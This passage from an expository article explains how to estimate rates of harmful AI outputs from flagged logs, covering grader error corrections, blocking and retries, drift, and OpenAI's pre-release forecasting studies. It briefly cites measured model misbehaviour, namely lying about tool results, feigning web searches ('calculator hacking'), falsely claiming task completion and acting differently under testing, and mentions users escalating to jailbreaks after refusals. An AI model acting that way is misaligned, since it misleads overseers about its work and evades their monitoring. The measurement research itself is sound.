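The correction also requires that the grader make mistakes at the same rates in the traffic as in the conversations used to test it. Suppose a new version of the company's AI model discusses sensitive subjects more openly but causes no more harm, and the grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. If the company keeps using the old rate, it will estimate about 53 harmful conversations per 100,000 instead of 31 and report that harm has risen by 70%.

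*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real graders. Fiedler had language models judge whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, one judge had an s − f of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by s − f, a value of 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold. In biology, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In some of his simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

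Careful use of the correction often gives very wide intervals. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, used it to measure how often 17 language models endorse authoritarian statements, with other models as judges, and included the uncertainty in the judges' error rates. In one test, the estimate for EuroLLM was 52%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 100%. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues describe the correction as optional. In production they prefer to publish the uncorrected rate and monitor the labelling model's error rates over time. The trend is readable as long as those error rates are stable, but the rate itself will be wrong by an amount that depends on the policy area.

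### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, combines many model labels with a few human ones without estimating s and f separately. The company first calculates the share of conversations that the model marks in a large sample. People then label a smaller random sample that the model has also graded, and the company subtracts the average difference between the model's labels and theirs:

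estimate = model's rate in the large sample − (model's rate − human rate) in the small sample

Suppose people label 50,000 more unflagged conversations and find about 16 harmful ones, while the model marks 64 as harmful. The model overcounts by 48 in 50,000, or 0.096%. Subtracting this from the model's 0.128% in the large sample gives 0.032%, which is almost exactly the true rate.

But the human labels alone would have given the same estimate, 16 in 50,000 or 0.032%, with less uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for comparing the methods. It also covers PPI++, a refined version that multiplies the model's contribution by a factor λ, chosen to minimize the uncertainty. PPI++ is the same as the ordinary method when λ = 1 and ignores the model when λ = 0.

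| Method | Uncertainty on the rate of 0.031% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 0.020% |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 0.018% |
| Human labels alone | ± 0.008% |
| PPI++ | ± 0.007% |

The best λ in this example is about 0.15, so PPI++ gives the model's grades little weight, because the model's 100 false marks add more noise than its 28 correct ones remove. If the false-positive rate were 0.01% and the model graded all the unflagged traffic, PPI++ would reduce the uncertainty to ± 0.005%, which would otherwise take about three times as many human labels.

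In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the condition under which a model grader with the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, given a fixed number of human labels. The model helps most when the true rate is near 50%. At a true rate of 0.031% and a sensitivity of 90%, the model meets their condition only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.022%, even if it grades unlimited conversations. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

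Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen to prediction-powered inference because it still works if harm is more common in the human-labelled set than in the traffic. This matters because companies often build test sets with many harmful examples. Suppose half of the human-labelled conversations are harmful. The model misses 10% of the harmful ones, so its harm rate for that set is about 5 percentage points lower than the human one. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the 0.128% and estimate that 5.1% of unflagged conversations are harmful. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.031%, as long as s and f are the same in both sets. If the human-labelled sample is properly random, PPI++ is the better choice.

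### Checking only what the model marks

Having people read 50,000 conversations is expensive and intrusive. It would be cheaper to have them read only the 128 conversations that the model marked. They would reject the 100 false marks and confirm 28 cases, so the company would no longer need the false-positive rate. Dividing 28 by the model's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 31 cases in the sample, or 3,100 ± 590 in all unflagged traffic. This estimate is almost as precise as having people read the whole sample of 100,000.

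Similarly, medical researchers usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*. But the grader's sensitivity then has to be estimated from other data, because the grader has become a second trigger, with its own efficiency and possibly its own zero-efficiency region. If the model doesn't recognise the third kind of harm at all, it will mark 19 of the other 21 cases in the sample, and the corrected total will again be 9,000. The company should therefore also have people read some of the unmarked conversations. Even 1,000 would be enough to rule out a problem on the scale of Company B's.

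*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which estimates how often models produce rare harmful outputs, points out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that a model judge does not detect.

### Rates from model graders in practice

The best-known published rates of this kind concern users rather than harmful outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI says these conversations are hard to detect and measure, and its estimates may change significantly. In a footnote, it says that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person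 in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the sensitivity or the false-positive rate behind these figures, so readers can't correct them. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce the whole 0.01% even if there were no real cases. If the sensitivity were 70% and there were no false positives, the true share would be 0.014%. False positives could distort the rate for users even more. If one marked message is enough to count a user, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 messages would give someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week a 0.1% chance of being counted. These calculations don't show that OpenAI's figures are too high, but the figures are low enough that small measurement errors matter a lot, as OpenAI acknowledges.

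The wording of the grader's instructions can matter even more. Anthropic has a tool in which Claude reads a sample of conversations, answers researchers' questions about each one and groups the answers into clusters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The results then overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. Both s and f are close to 100%, so s − f is close to zero and the correction can't fix the overestimate. Anthropic recommends giving Claude an explicit "nothing notable" option.

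Even with that option, the tool tends to describe behavior uncharitably. For example, Claude may describe an assistant that agrees with a user as showing "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, show how large the correction can be. They had a small language model read 2,977 British police incident logs and look for signs of mental illness, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They then reviewed 250 passages themselves, calculated how often each of the model's labels was wrong in each direction, and randomly relabelled all the passages 10,000 times according to those rates.

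| Sign | Share of incidents according to the model | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model often treated a single use of drugs as long-term misuse, and a stay in a hotel or hospital as homelessness. Relins and Birks could correct these errors with only 250 passages because the signs they were counting were fairly common. For something that occurs at a rate of 0.03%, 250 passages would reveal almost nothing about the false positives that matter.

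Their intervals are probably still too narrow. They reviewed 171 passages that the model had labeled as showing no sign of homelessness, and none contained one. Resampling a set with no missed cases always gives zero missed cases, as with the bootstrapping at Facebook. By the rule of three, the model could have missed signs of homelessness in up to 1.8% of such passages, which could add more than a percentage point to an estimate of 2.9%.

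### Disagreement over what counts as harm

Both corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't disagree, or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements. But OpenAI found that mental health clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a model's response to a difficult conversation was desirable. If the clinicians called half of the responses undesirable, they would have agreed half the time by chance, and 74% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5.

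Official records don't necessarily settle such questions either. Police control rooms had flagged some of the incidents that Relins and Birks studied. Of 34 incidents flagged for drugs, the model found strong evidence of substance misuse in only seven and no evidence in 11. Staff may have based some flags on information from outside the logs, and they probably applied others inconsistently. Relins and Birks did not treat the flags as the truth.

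In the running example, suppose two reviewers read the 128 marked conversations. They agree that 20 are harmful, but the first calls another four harmful and the second a different 16. They agree on 108 of the 128, or 84%, yet the first reviewer's labels lead to an estimate of about 2,700 harmful unflagged conversations and the second's to about 4,000. Reading more conversations would not bring these estimates together, because the reviewers are counting different things. Their agreement on all 100,000 conversations would be at least 99.9%, but only because nearly all are harmless.

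A detailed rubric can reduce such disagreement, but some will remain in borderline cases. The company could publish two rates, one for conversations that both reviewers call harmful and one for conversations that at least one reviewer calls harmful. Here the counts would be about 2,200 and 4,400 unflagged conversations.

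## Blocking, adaptation and drift

The classifier in the running example has so far only flagged conversations. Many real classifiers also block the response, which violates the fourth premise of the weighted sum, that the filter does not change what it measures.

A particle trigger meets this premise, because it can affect only whether the detector records the next collision. After the first stage of the ATLAS trigger accepts an event, it ignores the next four crossings so that the readouts don't overlap. According to *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2*, the trigger misses about 1% of events during this *dead time* when the first stage accepts 90,000 a second. The missed collisions happen just as they otherwise would, and whether a collision is missed depends very little on its content, so one overall factor corrects for the losses.

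A safety classifier can affect both the answer a user gets and what the user does next. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. When one fires, the request usually goes to a less capable Opus model, but Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

### Three rates of harm

Once a classifier blocks responses, "the rate of harmful output" can mean three things:

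- *Harm generated* is the share of conversations in which the model writes a harmful output, whether or not the filter stops it.
- *Harm delivered* is the share in which a harmful output reaches the user.
- *Harm without a filter* is the share that would contain a harmful output if the company switched the filter off.

Suppose the classifier in the running example blocks all 30,000 flagged responses and users accept this. The model still generates 10,000 harmful outputs, a rate of 0.1%, as it would without the filter. But only 3,100 reach users, a rate of 0.031%. None of these 3,100 are in the flagged log, because the classifier blocked all 6,900 harmful outputs that it flagged.

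The company can still try to estimate the delivered harm from the log. At an efficiency of 95%, the 5,700 explicit cases imply that the classifier missed 300. At 40%, the 1,200 indirect cases imply that it missed 1,800. The estimate is therefore 2,100 delivered outputs, which is 32% too low because it omits the third kind of harm. The same omission made the estimate of harm generated only 10% too low.

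Errors in the efficiency also matter more when estimating delivered harm. If the company believed that the efficiency for explicit harm was 93% instead of 95%, its estimate of all explicit harm would rise by only 2%, but its estimate of delivered explicit harm would rise by 43%, from 300 to 429. This problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because delivered harm becomes a smaller fraction of the total. A random sample of unflagged conversations avoids the problem by measuring delivered harm directly. The sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 3,100 ± 560.

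Some classifiers block a request before the model has written anything, and Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from later ones. If 4,000 of the 6,900 blocks come at this stage, the model generates 6,000 harmful outputs instead of the 10,000 it would have generated without the filter. The log then contains 4,000 requests with no answer to grade, and a grader can't assume that the model would have complied with them. The company could find out by having the model answer these requests afterwards without sending the answers to anyone.

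Switching models creates a similar gap. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. A grader who reads the answer the user received is then grading Opus 5. Counting these answers as Fable's would make Fable look safer than it is without its classifiers.

### Users who try again

After a block, some users rephrase the request or send it again. If automatic model switching is off, Anthropic's interface lets them edit the message and retry. Each attempt may appear in the log as a separate event, even though the user wanted only one thing.

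Suppose users in the running example retry after half of the 6,900 blocks, each time in a new conversation and seeking the same kind of harm. Then 3,450 of the 10,000 harmful conversations are repeat attempts, and only 6,550 are first attempts. Without a filter, users would have received the harmful output on the first attempt, for a total of 6,550 harmful outputs.

| Number of harmful outputs | Users accept the blocks | 4,000 blocks come before the model answers | Users retry after half of the blocks |
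|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Delivered | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Without a filter | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,550 |

Retries can make an effective filter look as if it has failed. If this company had first run the classifier without blocking, its log would have contained about 3,950 confirmed cases. After blocking began, the log would have contained 6,900, or 75% more, even though the number of harmful outputs reaching users fell from 6,550 to 3,100.

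Retries also change the efficiency. The classifier blocks explicit harm most often, so explicit harm produces most of the retries and makes up a larger share of all attempts than of first attempts. The efficiency is 69% over all attempts but 60% over first attempts, so the company can't use one figure in place of the other.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, provides some evidence on how users react to refusals. Language models' outputs are partly random, so the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases, using two public collections of conversations, including WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published. The refusals came from the models themselves, but a block by a classifier probably looks much the same to a user.

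Kireyev obtained reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A plain comparison of refused and answered users would have been misleading, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue however the model responds. For Koala-13b, the plain comparison suggests a drop of 21 points, but the adjusted estimate is 3 points.

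In 58% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal, users retried or rephrased the request, and in another 20% they escalated, for instance with jailbreak prompts. In the data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of all messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had just refused.

The same prompts also recur across conversations. One request, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once. If one person sent all ten, counting by attempt would give a refusal rate of 90% even though that person got what they wanted.

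Repeated attempts also make the usual uncertainties too small, because the formula for the weighted sum treats events as independent. When Kireyev accounted for repeated users, the standard error for GPT-3.5 Turbo became 6.55 times as large, which is equivalent to having about 1/43 as many independent conversations.

### From attempts to intentions

A company could group similar requests that a user sends within, say, a day and count each group once. The count would depend on how similar and how close in time the requests must be, so the company should publish the grouping rule with the rate. Users who switch accounts would still be counted several times.

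Grouping also shows how well the filter works against people who adapt. Suppose that 1,000 users ask for explicit harmful material and the classifier blocks 950 of them. Half of those blocked, 475 users, then try indirect wording. The classifier catches only 40% of indirect requests, so 285 of these users get through and the rest give up. Together with the 50 who were never blocked, 335 of the 1,000 users receive harmful material. The classifier has an efficiency of 95% for explicit harm but stops only 66.5% of the people who ask for it. If enough users learn to start with indirect wording, explicit cases will disappear from the log, and the company may conclude that demand has fallen.

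Some users leave a system after it refuses their requests. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about using chatbots for mental health support, one participant switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. Others accepted the refusal or gave up on the system. Their requests were not necessarily harmful, but someone who wants harmful output can switch just as easily. The first company's log would then show one blocked attempt, and any harmful output would occur in another company's traffic.

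It is therefore hard to measure how much harm would occur without a filter. Some people never ask because they expect to be blocked, and logs don't record how many. The company could switch the filter off for randomly chosen users, but it would then be delivering harmful outputs on purpose. Kireyev raises the same objection to experiments that turn refusals off, and instead uses chance variation in whether a model refuses. A classifier with a fixed threshold usually gives the same verdict on the same text, so there is little such variation to use. The method failed for Llama-2-13b-chat for a similar reason, because the model refused 68% of risky prompts and its refusals were too predictable.

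A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is monitoring or testing it.

### Stable periods

The filter's efficiency can change over time even if users don't react to it. Physicists deal with this by keeping the trigger's selection rules fixed for a known period. An ATLAS run usually lasts as long as one fill of the collider, often many hours, and consists of blocks of about a minute each. Operators may change prescales from one block to the next, and according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3*, they still did so in 2022. But to change the parameters of a selection algorithm, they have to stop the run and start a new one.

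ATLAS stores keys that identify the exact trigger configuration for every block, and its database keeps every configuration that has ever recorded data, so physicists can reproduce an old trigger's behaviour years later. The efficiency can in principle differ in every run, but Lendermann and colleagues explain that physicists determine it for the whole dataset or for large parts with stable conditions. If a trigger's definition has changed, such as its threshold, they split the data at that point before calculating weights.

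Trigger efficiency can drift even when the settings stay fixed, because the detector itself changes. CMS measures the energy of electrons and photons with crystals that lose some of their transparency under radiation and partly recover when it stops. A less transparent crystal gives a weaker signal for an electron of the same energy, so a fixed threshold becomes stricter in effect. A laser system monitors each crystal. *The CMS trigger system* (2016) reports that physicists made no correction in the first stage of the trigger in 2011, when the losses were small, but began weekly corrections in 2012. According to *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3*, from 2017 they updated the corrections twice a week, each time after an automated check of how the update would affect the trigger rates.

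For an AI company, the equivalent of a run is a period in which the classifier, its threshold, the AI model and the model's standing instructions all stay the same. The company would store the version of each with every conversation, measure the efficiency separately in each period, and add up the corrected totals. It would also have to keep its old classifiers so that it could still test them.

Suppose each half of the traffic in the running example contains 1,500 cases of indirect harm. At the midpoint, the company retrains its classifier, which raises the efficiency for indirect harm from 40% to 80%. The log then contains 600 confirmed cases from the first half and 1,200 from the second. If the company divides both counts by 40%, it gets 1,500 and 3,000 and concludes that indirect harm has doubled. Dividing each count by the efficiency for that half gives 1,500 both times.

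If the company releases a new AI model on the same day as a new classifier, it can't tell from the log alone whether the classifier has improved or the model has become worse. Running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic for a week would show how much of the change is due to the classifier. But the new model may also phrase its harmful outputs differently, so the company would have to measure the efficiency again even if it didn't change the classifier.

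Short periods leave little data. If the running example covers a month and the company changes something every day, each period contains only about 40 confirmed cases of indirect harm, and measuring the efficiency 30 times a month is impractical. Making several changes at once, at longer intervals, would help.

The traffic is harder to control than the software, because users' requests change with the news, the school year and the jailbreaks in circulation. In Kireyev's data, the refusal rate of one unchanged version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Once the analysis accounted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, adding the date made almost no difference, which suggests that the prompts had changed. An efficiency averaged over all harm can drift in the same way, so the company would have to repeat its measurements even when it has changed nothing.

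### Forecasts from regenerated responses

A company that is about to release a new model has no log for it at all. OpenAI tested a way of predicting the rates from unselected conversations with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
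2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a grader, here GPT-5 Thinking, check the response for each type of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given type is the forecast.
4. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

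They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts". OpenAI selected these real prompts because they had caused earlier models to misbehave, so the set resembles a flagged log. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content and three changes of model. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the selected prompts did so in seven (54%).

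Three of the six wrong predictions from the selected prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, although the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. Without these ties, the score is nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the selected prompts, a less impressive gap. The selected prompts were more clearly wrong about violent wrongdoing, where their share of unsafe answers moved in the opposite direction to the real rate in all three changes of model.

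The table gives the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in six of the 20 categories, per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Simulation | Selected prompts | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
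| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation's estimate of the rate was 21 times too low. An estimate that assumed no change since GPT-5.2 would have been only about three times too low.

The simulation was closer than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it did no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. This makes sense because the simulation adds errors of its own, which matter most when there is little change to predict.

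To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to its own users. Because the traffic was the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, partly because the software used to generate the responses differed from the production software. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. In a separate test on coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers used a language model to imitate the responses of tools. When it had enough information about the original task, another model could hardly tell the simulated version from the real one.

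Traffic drift also mattered. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

The researchers registered their first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. They improved the simulation afterwards, but froze the new forecasts before looking at the results. They later found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, and each correction made their method look worse. Their method now predicts rates better than the selected prompts in six of nine categories. This advantage is now barely significant (p = 0.047), and they no longer treat it as a confirmed prediction.

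They also looked for new types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and concluded that none occurred in more than about three in 100,000 responses. This assumes that their automated audit detects any new type that appears at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have caught one type, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1.

The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. People who want harmful output may well prefer a Temporary Chat, so the real rates in the table could be too low for ChatGPT as a whole. Because the method regenerates only one response, it can't show how users would react to it, including whether they would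 retry after a refusal.

### What selected prompts could not supply

To convert the share of unsafe answers to selected prompts into a rate in real traffic, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models, for which they had both figures. They needed the real rates that OpenAI had already measured on unselected conversations, so a company with only a log of flagged conversations could not have used this method.

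Even with this help, the conversion failed for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the selected prompts, so the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000, 16 times too low. This is probably because developers fix the failures they know about, so prompts that drew unsafe answers from old models are a poor guide to a new model's failures.

The study didn't test efficiency corrections on a flagged log, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But it shows that data selected for past failures can be misleading even about the direction of a change.

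### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't randomly sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They had five OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates in 19 categories with those in production. Both sets of responses passed through OpenAI's full safety systems, so the rates describe the product people use rather than the model alone.

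The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This is better than one might expect, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and two-thirds of them contain at most two user messages. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 1.75-fold with recent production data and 2.44-fold with WildChat.

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. They associate these six with agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. The six include lying about tools, calculator hacking and claiming to have finished a task. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. They probably used a different measure for it, and a few extreme misses may account for most of it. Larger errors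 in these categories are still plausible, because WildChat contains hardly any agentic conversations. Codex handles far more agentic work than ChatGPT, so forecasts for it could be even worse.

WildChat is also a selected sample, since its users volunteered, but nobody chose the conversations because a model had failed in them. Its main advantage over the selected prompts is that it gives a rate directly, without fitting a line to earlier production data. It was hardly better at predicting direction, identifying the model with the higher rate in 64% of comparisons, while the selected prompts were right in 16 of 27 cases (59%), though the two tests covered different categories.
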